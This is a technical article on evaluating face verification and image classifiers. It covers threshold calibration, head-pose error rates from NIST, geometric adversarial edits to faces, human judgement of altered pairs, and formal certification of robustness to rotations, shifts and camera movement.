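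The system should still accept a photograph after ordinary editing. Xie and colleagues resized pictures by up to 15%, shifted them by up to 15% of their width and height, rotated them by up to 5° and slightly changed their colours. One encoder failed to verify only 0.1% of 3,705 faces edited this way, but 7% after they trained it against pixel attacks. The training made the encoder more resistant to attackers who knew its weights, but somewhat less resistant to those who didn't.

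Xie and colleagues call these failures false positives because the system raises a false alarm, but in face verification they are false non-matches. Part of the increase may come from the threshold, because training can lower all of an encoder's scores and the only threshold they describe is a similarity of 0.7. Recalibrating it might have recovered some of the lost matches, but the system would also have accepted more altered faces.

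### Calibrating the threshold

Testers set the threshold using the scores of different-person pairs. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold, κ, as the lowest value that keeps the false match rate at or below the target. For a target of 1 in 10,000 and a million different-person pairs, κ lies just above the 101st highest score, so 100 pairs pass.

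The threshold therefore depends on a few unusually similar pairs, and a small sample may contain hardly any. A common rule is to test enough pairs to expect at least 30 false matches. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, this takes 300,000 pairs, which 776 people can provide, since 776 × 775 / 2 = 300,700. At 1 in a million, it takes 7,747 people. These are minimums, because pairs that share a person are not independent. Someone with a common type of face may produce several false matches. Dai and colleagues estimate that, at a false match rate of 1 in a million, the 15.6 million different-person comparisons in IJB-C are equivalent to only about 2.7 million independent ones.

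The people used for calibration also shouldn't appear in the encoder's training data. Training pushes those people's embeddings apart, which makes their highest different-person scores too low and therefore sets the threshold too low. Dai and colleagues found that most of the people in one test set were also in the training data. When they removed those people and recalculated the threshold, the false non-match rate was 3.6 times as high at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and 13.9 times as high at 1 in a million. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect.

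### A test with the wrong input and threshold

Parlayıcı and colleagues examined tests of software that adds a faint pattern to photographs, meant to stop face recognition systems from matching them to the people they show. Of 13 methods published between 2021 and 2026, only one, from 2021, came with a test that detected and aligned the faces. The tests for most of the others resized the whole photograph to the encoder's input size or cropped it to the detector's box.

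Parlayıcı and colleagues compared whole-image resizing with proper alignment on the same protected pictures. With alignment, one standard method's success rate fell from 54.8% to 24.4%, while a second method's fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. The 2021 method's rate rose from 17.8% to 42.9%, because its patterns were made for aligned faces. Whole-image resizing therefore distorted both the methods' scores and their ranking.

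Most of the first method's loss came from resampling. Whole-image resizing shrinks 256 pixels to 112, while alignment shrinks only about 199 pixels to 112, which makes the face 1.28 times as large. To test the effect of the sampling positions, Parlayıcı and colleagues shifted only those positions, by half a pixel of the 112-pixel image. With one encoder, the standard method's success rate fell from 66.0% to 10.5%. The second method lost at most 3.5 percentage points with any encoder.

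The large drop shows that a tester can't treat resizing as a minor detail. However, the first method's pattern depended on one exact set of sampling positions, and unaltered photographs are much less sensitive, so the drop doesn't mean that half a pixel changes the result for half of all ordinary face pairs.

Ten of the methods also used the same four thresholds, one for each encoder. Researchers had copied these numbers from study to study since 2021. They were supposed to give a false match rate of 1%, but Parlayıcı and colleagues found the following:

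| Encoder | Copied threshold | Correct threshold, aligned faces | Correct threshold, whole images | Actual false match rate, aligned faces | Actual false match rate, whole images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

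The copied thresholds were roughly right for aligned faces but too low for whole images. Photographs of different people often have similar backgrounds and framing, which raises their similarity scores. The calibration pictures had no identity labels, so a few pairs could have shown the same person. A second calibration with one labelled picture per person gave a similar result, with false match rates of 1.5% to 8.9% on whole images.

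A low threshold accepts more pairs of strangers, but also more same-person pairs whose scores have fallen. In these tests, it made methods for hiding a face look less effective than they were and methods for impersonating someone look more effective. When Parlayıcı and colleagues corrected the thresholds, the success rates of two impersonation methods fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%. In a test of rotations or shifts, a low threshold would likewise understate false non-matches and overstate false matches.

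A threshold from a supplier's documentation needs checking too. Parlayıcı and colleagues sent 300 different-person pairs to the commercial service Face++. At the threshold documented for a 0.1% false match rate, the service accepted 1.7% of the pairs (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 3.8%).

### Repeated tries and false matches

A worst-case search gives every pair many chances to cross the threshold. This matters most for different-person pairs, because a single crossing lets an impostor in.

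The grid that Engstrom and colleagues used had 775 combinations of rotation and shift. Suppose an impostor may try all of them, and the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 for each. The chance of at least one match is then at most

775 × 1/10,000 = 7.75%

This limit holds whether or not the tries are independent. If they were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.9999⁷⁷⁵, or about 7.5%. The scores for slightly different angles of the same photograph are strongly correlated, so the actual chance is lower. If all 775 tries always gave the same decision, it would be 0.01%.

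Suppose a model has a false match rate of 0.01%, and a tester finds that 2% of different-person pairs match at one or more points on the grid. This doesn't show that movement makes strangers look more alike. To show that, the tester would need to find a false match rate clearly above 0.01% at particular angles or shifts.

The 7.75% is an average over randomly chosen strangers. An impostor who can pick a passport belonging to someone with a similar face has a better chance of being accepted.

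An operator could keep the overall risk below 1 in 10,000 by setting the false match rate for each try at 1 in 7.75 million, but the higher threshold would reject more legitimate travellers. Limiting the number of tries is easier. With three tries at 1 in 10,000 each, the chance of a false match is at most 0.03%.

The same problem arises when the software makes several comparisons by itself. Xie and colleagues' system checks several slightly shifted crops and accepts a face if any of them matches. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured how far the threshold has to rise when a system uses the best of several comparisons, in their case using several photographs of one person. To keep the false match rate at 1%, one encoder needed a threshold of 0.228 for a single comparison, 0.296 for the best of four and 0.322 for the best of nine.

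### A protocol for testing pairs

For a system like the border kiosk, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Recruit people who don't appear in the encoder's training data, and take a document photograph and a live picture of each. Divide them into a calibration group and a test group.
2. Run the calibration group's unmoved pictures through the complete system, and set κ from the different-person scores.
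3. In the test group, pair each document photograph with the same person's live picture and with other people's live pictures.
4. Move the live picture before face detection, using the whole plausible range. Leave the document photograph unchanged.
5. Run detection, alignment and the encoder again for every movement, and compare the score with the original κ.
6. If the detector finds no face, count the pair as rejected and record the reason.

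Keeping κ fixed matters because an installed system doesn't recalibrate itself when someone tilts their head. Suppose tilting raises the false match rate from 0.01% to 0.03%. If the tester raises κ to bring it back to 0.01%, the report will show more false non-matches and hide the security problem.

Different-person and same-person pairs require different numbers of people. The calibration group needs at least 776 people for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and the test group needs as many if the tester wants to check that rate. But 776 same-person pairs would produce only about eight rejections at a false non-match rate of 1%. Getting 30 rejections would take 3,000 pairs, preferably from 3,000 people, because pictures of the same person tend to fail together.

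The main results fit in a small table:

| Test | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No movement | Share rejected | Share accepted |
| One random movement | Share rejected | Share accepted |
| All movements tested | Share rejected at least once | Share accepted at least once |
| Change in similarity | Average and largest fall | Average and largest rise |

The last row is useful because scores can change with little effect on error rates. At the pattern strengths Parlayıcı and colleagues tested for the standard method, alignment lowered the success rate by 2.7 to 22.2 percentage points, with the smallest drop where the rate was already close to 0% or 100%. The average change in similarity stayed between 0.028 and 0.037. A verification system with almost no errors could similarly lose much of its safety margin before its error rates changed.

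The report should also give κ, the calibration method, the detector, the crop size, the number of people and the number of missed faces. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) calculates error rates both overall and for each demographic group. This is worth doing for moved pictures too, because the landmark software may make larger errors on some groups' faces.

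## Testing face verification: head pose and altered facial geometry

Alignment can't undo a turn of the head or a change to facial features made with editing software. Testers can study head pose using real photographs of known people, but they usually have to study altered features using digitally manipulated images, so they first have to establish whether each image still shows the same person.

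### NIST's results for turned heads

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) continuously tests face verification software on photographs that the developers never see. NIST used to call this work the Face Recognition Vendor Test and now calls the verification part the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. In February 2023, NIST added a category for faces turned by at least 45°. According to Biometric Update's *Paravision takes top spot in accuracy matching to NIST’s new high-angle dataset*, the category compares non-frontal portraits with pictures taken at a border.

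The table gives false non-match rates from NIST's results as of 19 October 2026, with one algorithm per developer. The figures come from *FRTE 1:1 Verification* by Neurotechnology, which is one of the developers that NIST tests.

| Pictures compared | False match rate | Lowest false non-match rate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photograph and border picture | 1 in a million | 0.14% | 0.78% |
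| The same, with 45° or more of yaw | 1 in a million | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border pictures | 1 in a million | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border picture and kiosk picture | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

From the first row to the second, the lowest error rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the median becomes about five times as high. A good result on frontal pictures therefore doesn't guarantee a good one on turned faces. Neurotechnology's own algorithm was close to the leader on the first row (0.19%) but had four times the leader's error rate on the second (0.96%). Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a new algorithm from the company ROC came fourth on police mugshots and 14th on turned portraits.

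The best result for turned faces has hardly changed in three years. Biometric Update gives the leader's false non-match rate in June 2023 as "0.0025 percent", but this figure is almost certainly a proportion, equal to 0.25%. Many of the remaining failures may have little to do with pose. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides by a NIST researcher, lists very poor picture quality, long-term ageing, childhood and injury as the main remaining causes of error.

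The kiosk row most closely matches the border kiosk described earlier, and its error rates are much higher even though the threshold is looser. Many of the kiosk pictures have a considerable downward pitch. Some also cut off part of the face or have other people in the background, so we can't tell from this row how much of the error comes from pose.

None of these rows isolates a yaw of 10°, the limit chosen for the example kiosk. Grother describes a "capture envelope" within which developers can expect face recognition to work. Its pose limits are the same as those for a passport portrait, including 5° of yaw. The kiosk's limit is just outside this envelope and NIST's 45° category is far outside it, so an operator still has to measure the range in between.

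The threshold also complicates the comparison. Grother's slides show that false non-matches and false matches become more common as yaw increases. Neurotechnology's description suggests that NIST used turned faces for the different-person pairs too. If so, the threshold for this category would be stricter than one set on frontal pictures, and a kiosk that keeps its frontal threshold would reject fewer turned travellers than the table suggests but accept more turned impostors.

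An operator can reduce both errors by refusing pictures outside the tested range. NIST also tests software that measures pitch, yaw and roll, and reports that all submitted algorithms had some success at measuring picture quality. That is too weak a result to rely on, so the operator should check the angle estimates on pictures from the kiosk's own camera.

### Averages and individual travellers

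A false non-match rate of 0.24% could mean that the software fails nearly everyone about once in 400 attempts, or that it fails one person in 400 every time and never fails anyone else. NIST's figures are averages over many pairs, so they don't show which is true. They also don't show the smallest turn at which the software stops recognising a particular person.

To find out whether the same people keep failing, a tester has to photograph each person at many angles. A short video of each person slowly turning their head is an easy way to do this, and also shows how the similarity score falls as the angle grows.

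An average over everyone can also hide large differences between groups. In an example from Grother, an algorithm with a nominal false match rate of about 1 in 33,000 had a rate of about 1 in 1,550 for some groups of men aged 20 to 35 from the same part of the world. A test of head pose should therefore include pairs of different people with similar age, sex and origin.

Grother's slides also describe a test with many photographs of one person. Ten algorithms searched for a 2004 portrait of Grother in a collection with 12 million other people, using other photographs of Grother. Searches with a photograph at 90° of yaw and another at 55° of pitch both returned the portrait first, with a high score. The algorithms still missed a few photographs, including one for which the portrait was not among the first 50 results.

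This shows that a full profile can contain enough information to identify someone, but one person's photographs can't show how often that happens. ROC (2024) reports that several algorithms put the right person first in about 95% of searches that compared frontal and profile mugshots, using a database of 1.6 million. These searches ranked candidates and didn't compare two pictures against a threshold, so the remaining 5% isn't a false non-match rate.

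Developers can run their own tests with CPLFW, a public collection of faces in different poses. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes it as having 11,652 pictures of 3,968 people. Its standard test has 3,000 same-person and 3,000 different-person pairs. Under the rule that a test needs 30 expected false matches, 3,000 different-person pairs are enough to check a false match rate of 1%, but a border system needs a rate thousands of times lower.

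### Moving a face's landmarks

Editing software can change the shape of the face itself. Dabouei and colleagues, in *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces* (2018), located 68 landmarks on each photograph, such as points along the jaw and around the eyes. They moved these points slightly and warped the rest of the picture smoothly to match. With full access to the recognition network, they made it misidentify 99.86% of the faces.

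Moving each landmark separately can leave a face visibly distorted, so they also tried dividing the landmarks into five groups: the jaw, the nose, the mouth, and each eye with its eyebrow. Each group could only move or change size as a whole, and the two eyes had to stay level and change size equally. The success rate rose slightly, to 99.96%.

Grouping the landmarks did not make the changes smaller. Dabouei and colleagues removed their limit on how far the landmarks could move because they considered the grouping enough to keep the faces similar. Grouping keeps the picture looking like a face, but it doesn't guarantee that the face still looks like the same person's. A face with a slightly wider nose and higher eyes, for example, can look natural and still look like someone else. The researchers did not ask people to check whether the altered faces still looked like the same person.

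The test also differed from verification because the network had to choose one name from a list of 10,575 people, and it failed whenever another name scored higher than the right one. In verification, the altered face fails only if its similarity to the other photograph drops below the threshold. The 99.86% figure is therefore not a false non-match rate. It also describes networks from 2018.

Such changes are more of a risk for document photographs than for live pictures. A traveller can't change the position of their nose at a kiosk, but a passport applicant may be able to submit an edited picture. Grother warns that some countries accept photographs supplied by applicants. If the edited picture doesn't match the traveller at the border, they may only be sent to a staffed desk. The edit is more serious if the passport agency searches its database for people with two identities, because it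 could help an applicant avoid being found.

### When a warped face is still the same person

In another experiment, Dabouei and colleagues gradually changed eight properties of each face, such as the size of the mouth and the position of the nose. On average, the network's confidence in the correct identity was highest when the face had its true proportions. A useful recogniser should be sensitive to proportions, at least to some extent, because they differ between people and help identify them.

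Suppose two brothers look alike, except that one has eyes 62 mm apart and the other 64 mm. In a picture where the first brother's eyes are 60 pixels apart, moving them about two pixels farther apart gives him his brother's spacing. If a system then rejects the edited picture, it may be responding correctly to a difference between two people. A system that ignored all such changes would have more trouble telling the brothers apart. Grother names twins and siblings as a cause of high similarity scores between different people.

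However, a system can't require proportions to match exactly, because they vary between pictures of the same person. Camera distance changes the gaps between features in the picture, a smile moves the corners of the mouth, and weight gain widens the jaw.

A tester can therefore decide whether to require a match by asking what could have caused the change. If a closer camera, a smile or a few years of ageing could have caused it, the system should usually still match the face. If only the nose has moved sideways, only software or surgery is likely to have caused it, and there is no obvious reason to require a match. This rule is harder to apply when an edit combines several small changes that are each plausible alone.

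### Searching with a face generator

One way to avoid implausible warps is to let a face generator make the changes. StyleGAN is a network that turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. Earlier researchers had found directions in this space of numbers that change one attribute of the face at a time. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2023), searched along five of them: pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. They limited the search with

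(pose/0.5)² + (age/0.5)² + (gender/0.2)² + (smile/0.8)² + (glasses/0.5)² ≤ 1

Each term is the distance moved in one direction divided by the largest distance allowed in that direction. Using the full allowance for pose leaves nothing for the other attributes, and using half the allowance in each of four directions also reaches the limit.

They generated 100,000 people and attacked 5,000 of them. An attack succeeded if the altered face matched someone else in the collection better than its own original. They searched for alterations using gradients, starting from ten different points.

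| Recognition model | Faces that survived the search |
|---|---|
| ArcFace | 84.9% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 76.9% |
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 71.0% |

For all three models, the successful attacks used a larger share of the allowed change for eyeglasses than for any other attribute. Pose came second for ArcFace, and age for the FaceNet models. Smile and gender came last. These rankings depend on how much change was allowed for each attribute, so a larger allowance for smiling might have moved it up the list.

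Identification also got worse as the collection grew. About 85% of the attacked faces were still identified correctly among 5,000 people, but only about 70% were among a million, because there were more strangers to mistake them for. These percentages don't carry over to a kiosk that compares two photographs at a fixed threshold, since the size of a collection doesn't affect that comparison.

Pérez and colleagues also searched for the smallest change that would fool each model. This second search fooled ArcFace on all 5,000 faces, but only three of the changes were within the limit, compared with about 755 from the first search. A tester who used only the second search would have reported that ArcFace was more than 99.9% robust within the limit.

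They then tried to prove that no change within the limit could alter the answer, using a version of each model that averages its answers over many random changes. They could prove this for so few faces that they call the result "remarkably low". They conclude that stronger attacks could fool the models, but a missing proof doesn't show a successful attack exists. Any proof applies only to the averaged model and to faces the generator can produce.

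### Does the generator preserve identity?

Pérez and colleagues chose the five allowances by looking at many generated faces and judging how far each attribute could change. They write that the resulting faces "arguably" belong to the original person. The results depend heavily on the limit. For ArcFace, 98.3% of the faces survived when the whole limit was a quarter of its original size, and 4.1% survived when it was eight times as large. They acknowledge that going beyond the original limit could change the person's identity.

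The generator's pictures can also contain artefacts, and its directions are not completely separate, so changing the pose may also alter the apparent age or the shape of the face. The allowance of 0.5 for pose has no unit, so a reader can't compare it with a limit of 10°. A tester could make that comparison possible by measuring the yaw of the generated faces with pose software.

A real photograph of a turned head shows a known person, but the identity of a generated face is a matter of judgement because there are no identity documents or other photographs to check it against. A second recognition model used to check identity may make the same mistakes as the first. If both wrongly decide that a face belongs to someone else, the check will discard a failure that the tester wants to find.

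### A fixed set of altered faces

Searching for the worst change to every face takes time and expertise. In the 2025 work that introduced a test suite called RobFace, Zhang and Sun tried to avoid this by preparing the altered faces in advance. The suite includes changes to pixel values as well as glasses, masks, lighting, ageing, lens distortion and up to 45° of head pose. They built it in three steps:

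1. Choose the kinds of change and set a limit for each.
2. Generate altered faces that are likely to fool several recognition systems at once.
3. Select a combination of these faces on which the scores of various systems agree closely with the results of slower methods.

To use the suite, a tester runs the system on each pair of faces and counts the correct decisions. One part, with glasses covering up to 5% of the picture, has 2,334 pairs. Zhang and Sun report that the scores were consistent with those from slower methods for each kind of change, including on systems they had not used to build the suite. Testing was more than 200 times faster.

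This agreement is a correlation across systems, so a system that does well on the suite also tends to do well under a full search. That makes the suite useful for comparing two versions of a product, but a score of 90% on it doesn't mean that worst-case robustness is 90%. Zhang and Sun explain that, among the slower methods, the theoretical ones apply only to limits on pixel values, so for head pose the stronger evidence has to come from agreement with searches.

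A fixed suite's pictures are already the size that many encoders receive after alignment, so they test little of the earlier steps in a complete system. Developers could also train on the published faces and raise their scores without improving anything else. Zhang and Sun therefore let testers generate a new version from a secret random number.

More recent evidence on altered facial geometry is scarce. The November 2026 survey by Kilany and Mahfouz compares eight ways of attacking face recognition, and the only geometric one is the 2018 method with grouped landmarks. The survey leaves out the generator search of Pérez and colleagues, so it may also have missed newer tests.

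### Asking people about the altered pairs

For faces that software has altered, the most direct check is to ask people whether the two pictures show the same person. A tester can do this as follows:

1. Alter real photographs, and pair each altered face with a different photograph of the same person. If people see the original instead, they can match the hair, lighting and background.
2. Mix in unaltered same-person pairs, along with pairs of different people who look alike, so that "same" is not always the right answer.
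3. Recruit people who don't know the faces, and don't tell them what the model decided.
4. Set the level of agreement in advance. With 20 people per pair, the tester might require at least 16 to answer "same".
5. If a pair reaches this level, count a rejection by the model as an error. If four or fewer people answer "same", treat the identity as lost. Anything in between belongs in the "withheld" group.

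If everyone guessed, 16 or more people would answer "same" for only 0.6% of pairs. People who tend to answer "same" when unsure would pass more pairs, and testers could detect this tendency from their answers to the different-person pairs. The report should also state who the judges were. A 2018 study listed by NIST treats forensic examiners and "superrecognizers" (people with an exceptional memory for faces) as separate groups, and results from either group may not apply to ordinary viewers.

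The tester should not use this check to discard real photographs. Noyes and Jenkins found that people who don't know someone often fail to match photographs of that person taken from different distances, so many of those pairs would fail a requirement of 80% agreement. When records establish who is in each photograph, people's answers show how hard the pair is but don't change the correct answer.

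Checking only the model's failures reduces the work. For ArcFace in the study by Pérez and colleagues, collecting 20 judgements on each of about 755 failures would take about 21 hours at five seconds per judgement, plus the time for the control pairs. If people decided that 40% of the altered faces no longer showed the same person, about 453 failures would remain. The share of faces that survived would then rise from 84.9% to 90.9%, or less if a new search found acceptable changes that fooled the model on some of the faces whose alterations were rejected.

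The tester can also show people the altered face next to the stranger whom the model chose. If people judge that these two faces belong to the same person as often as they match the altered face to its real owner, a careful person could make the model's mistake too.

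## Proving that no transformation in the range changes the answer

A search can't try every angle in a range, because there are infinitely many, so it may miss a failure between the angles it tests. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no angle in the range changes the model's answer.

Whole-pixel shifts can be tested exhaustively. A range of 8 pixels in every direction contains only 17 × 17 = 289 of them, so if the model gives the same answer on all 289, that is a proof. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) mentions this kind of brute force as an option for shifts with black borders. Rotations, changes of scale and shifts by a fraction of a pixel vary continuously, so they need a different method.

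A proof can fail because the method is too imprecise, even when no transformation in the range changes the answer. The share of pictures with a certificate is therefore a lower limit on worst-case robustness, whereas a search for transformations that change the answer gives an upper limit.

### Bounding two pixels by hand

One way to prove robustness is to calculate how far each pixel's value can change over the range, then work out how far those changes could move the model's scores. Suppose a pixel lies between neighbours with values a and b. If the picture shifts by a fraction t of a pixel, bilinear interpolation gives the pixel the value

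(1 − t)a + tb

Take a row of three pixels with values 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and let t range from 0 to 0.5. After the shift, the first two pixels have the values

p₁ = (1 − t) · 0.2 + t · 0.6 = 0.2 + 0.4t

p₂ = (1 − t) · 0.6 + t · 1.0 = 0.6 + 0.4t

So p₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and p₂ lies between 0.6 and 0.8. A small linear classifier outputs "edge" if the second pixel is brighter than the first by more than c, so that its margin, p₂ − p₁ − c, is positive. Taking the lowest p₂ and the highest p₁ shows that the margin is at least 0.6 − 0.4 − c = 0.2 − c.

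| c | Shift t | Range of p₁ | Range of p₂ | Lowest margin from the bounds | True margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Certified |
| 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.8 | −0.05 | 0.15 | No proof |
| 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Certified |
| 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Certified |

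With c = 0.25, the answer never changes, but the first attempt to prove this fails. If we split the range in half, the proof succeeds on each half, and the two halves together cover every shift.

The first attempt failed because the bounds treat the two pixels as independent. The value p₁ = 0.4 occurs only at t = 0.5, and p₂ = 0.6 occurs only at t = 0, so no shifted picture contains both. Narrower pieces reduce this error but don't remove it. If c were 0.39, the true margin would be 0.01, and the proof would need 21 pieces.

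### From pixels to a network's scores

A neural network repeats two operations many times. It adds up its inputs with positive and negative weights, then usually replaces negative totals with zero. A verifier, which is a program that looks for such proofs, can follow the pixel bounds through these operations:

1. Divide the range into pieces, such as 1° of rotation each.
2. Calculate the lowest and highest value of every pixel over one piece.
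3. For each weighted total, find the lowest possible value by combining the lowest inputs where the weight is positive with the highest inputs where it is negative. Do the reverse for the highest possible value.
4. Replace any negative bound with zero, as the network does with negative totals.
5. Repeat the last two steps for each layer, leaving out the replacement with zero after the last one, where the totals are the labels' scores.
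6. Certify the piece if the correct label's lowest score is above every rival's highest score. Otherwise, split the piece and try again.

The picture has a certificate once every piece of the range passes. The check uses interval bounds, which are quick to calculate but tend to loosen as they pass through the network, because each layer can again combine values that never occur together.

### Using lines instead of intervals

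In the example, keeping the formulas for p₁ and p₂ would have avoided the problem. Subtracting one from the other cancels the 0.4t term and leaves a margin of exactly 0.4 − c, so even the case with c = 0.39 would pass without splitting.

A rotation is harder because the point from which a pixel takes its value moves along an arc and passes between different neighbours, so the value follows a curve with kinks. Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, presented DeepG, which encloses this curve between two sloping lines:

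Aθ + B ≤ pixel value at angle θ ≤ A′θ + B′

Because every pixel's lines depend on the same θ, the verifier can keep track of which pixels brighten and darken together. DeepG finds the lower line in three steps, and the upper line in the same way:

1. Rotate the picture by a sample of angles and fit the closest line that stays below all the sampled values.
2. Calculate a limit, L, on how quickly the gap between the curve and the line can change.
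3. Lower the line enough to stay below the curve between the samples too.

The third step works by dividing the range, of width w, into N equal parts and measuring the gap in the middle of each. Between those points, the gap can't be smaller than

smallest measured gap − L · w / 2N

If this number is negative, the line must move down by that amount. In one test on handwritten digits, L was about 0.5 per degree. With a range of 1° and about 250 parts, the term L · w / 2N is only about 0.001, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

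Lines still leave some imprecision, because replacing negative totals with zero puts a bend in the calculation that a straight line can't match. If a total z lies between −1 and 1, the best line above the bend is (z + 1)/2, which is 0.5 too high when z is zero. These errors add up from layer to layer.

### Super-DeepG

DeepG was too slow for large tests. In April 2026, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues published a faster version, Super-DeepG, in *Certified geometric robustness*. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wants to verify networks that find runways during landing.

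DeepG solves an optimisation problem for every pixel to fit the first line. Cohen and colleagues proved that the best line always touches at least one of the sampled points, so Super-DeepG only has to compare the best line through each point. It also measures the gaps in one pass instead of repeatedly splitting the worst part. A graphics processor can then handle all the pixels at once.

They tested both versions on the first 100 test pictures of each collection. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

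| Pictures and range | Size of each piece | Correct without movement | Certified by DeepG | Certified by Super-DeepG | Seconds per picture: DeepG, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 211, 0.4 |
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 6° | 98% | 86% | 86% | 48, 1.1 |
| MNIST, shift ±1 pixel on both axes | 0.2 pixels | 99% | 98% | 98% | 461, 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 1° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,390, 7.6 |
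| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 1% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248, 0.8 |
| TinyImageNet, rotation ±5° | 0.02° | 59% | Not feasible | 18% | Not feasible, 3.7 |

The first two rows use the same network and range, but the certified share is 12 percentage points higher with the smaller pieces. A low certified share can therefore result from the verifier's settings rather than a weakness in the model.

In the first row, Super-DeepG was 526 times as fast as DeepG, partly because it ran on a graphics processor while DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

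Cohen and colleagues also compared Super-DeepG with a tool that uses interval bounds. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, the interval tool certified 23% of the pictures for rotations of ±10°, even with the range split into ten million pieces. Super-DeepG certified 65% with 20 pieces. On another network, trained specifically for the interval tool, both tools certified about 63%. Training can thus make up for the imprecision of interval bounds, but verifying an existing network requires more precise ones.

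### Camera movement in front of a flat scene

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the method to a camera that moves through space. A homography is the perspective change that relates two views of a flat surface, such as a road sign. The team, from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the company Safe Intelligence, calculates it as

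H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹

R is the camera's rotation, t is its change of position, n is the direction the surface faces, and d is the surface's distance. K contains the focal length and the centre of the picture. If the camera only rotates, t is zero and n and d drop out of the formula, so the result holds for scenes of any shape.

When a camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, a pixel u columns from the centre of the new picture takes its value from column

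u₀ = F tan(arctan(u/F) + ψ)

of the old one, if it lies on the horizontal line through the centre. With a focal length F of 1,000 pixels and a turn of 5°, the content at the centre moves by 87 pixels and the content 500 pixels to one side moves by 114. No plain shift can imitate this.

Durand and colleagues enclosed each pixel's curve between lines made of straight segments, which fit more closely than single straight lines. They tested 100 pictures from each of three collections, including GTSRB, which contains traffic signs. The table shows the certified shares from May 2026, with yaw, pitch and roll referring to camera movements.

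| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0 to 1 metre | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 metre | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 metre | 53% | 24% | 0% |
| Average seconds to bound the pixels | 42 | 1,859 | 293 |
| Average seconds to verify the network | 8 | 41 | 5,324 |

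Roll and sideways movement had the highest shares on CIFAR-10. In this set-up, roll is exactly an in-plane rotation and sideways movement exactly a shear. Durand and colleagues point out that training often includes such changes.

The zeros for traffic signs don't prove that the network fails on every sign, because the verifier ran out of time in 178 cases. Even when the verifier finds a picture within the pixel bounds that the network gets wrong, it may be a picture that no camera movement can produce.

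The angles and distances should also be interpreted cautiously. Nobody knows which cameras took the CIFAR-10 photographs, so Durand and colleagues chose focal lengths that gave changes that looked reasonable. For changes of position, they treated each picture as a flat surface, although most CIFAR-10 photographs show three-dimensional objects.

The certified share for yaw on MNIST fell from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and 0% at 10°. Some of this decline may come from looser bounds, because wider ranges are harder to enclose with lines. The border also made a difference on CIFAR-10, where the certified share for yaw of up to 2.5° was 34% with black borders and 42% with mirrored ones.

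In a more realistic test, Durand and colleagues examined a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. For this network, which had no robustness training, they certified 16% of the pictures for camera movements of 10 cm and only 1% for rotations of 1°.

### Voting over random transformations

Another approach changes the classifier to make the proof easier. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) describes a classifier that rotates each picture by many random angles, runs an ordinary classifier on every copy and returns the most common label. The angles are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

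If turning a picture twice gave the same result as turning it once by the total angle, the proof would be short. An attacker who turns the picture by 5° merely moves the centre of the bell curve by 5°. The two curves overlap, so the votes can change only by a limited amount. The winning label is certain to stay the same for every angle up to

r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the winner's share of the votes and p_B is the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left.

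Suppose σ is 10°, the winner has 90% of the votes, and a single rival has the other 10%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and r is 12.8°. In the worst case, all the winner's votes come from angles below 12.8°. If an attacker turns the picture by 12.8°, the bell curve is centred on that angle and the vote is tied.

The system can try only a finite number of angles, so it cannot know the true shares and uses a cautious estimate of p_A. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, p_A is at least 99.5% with 99% confidence, and r is about 26° for the same σ. A larger radius would need more copies or a wider bell curve.

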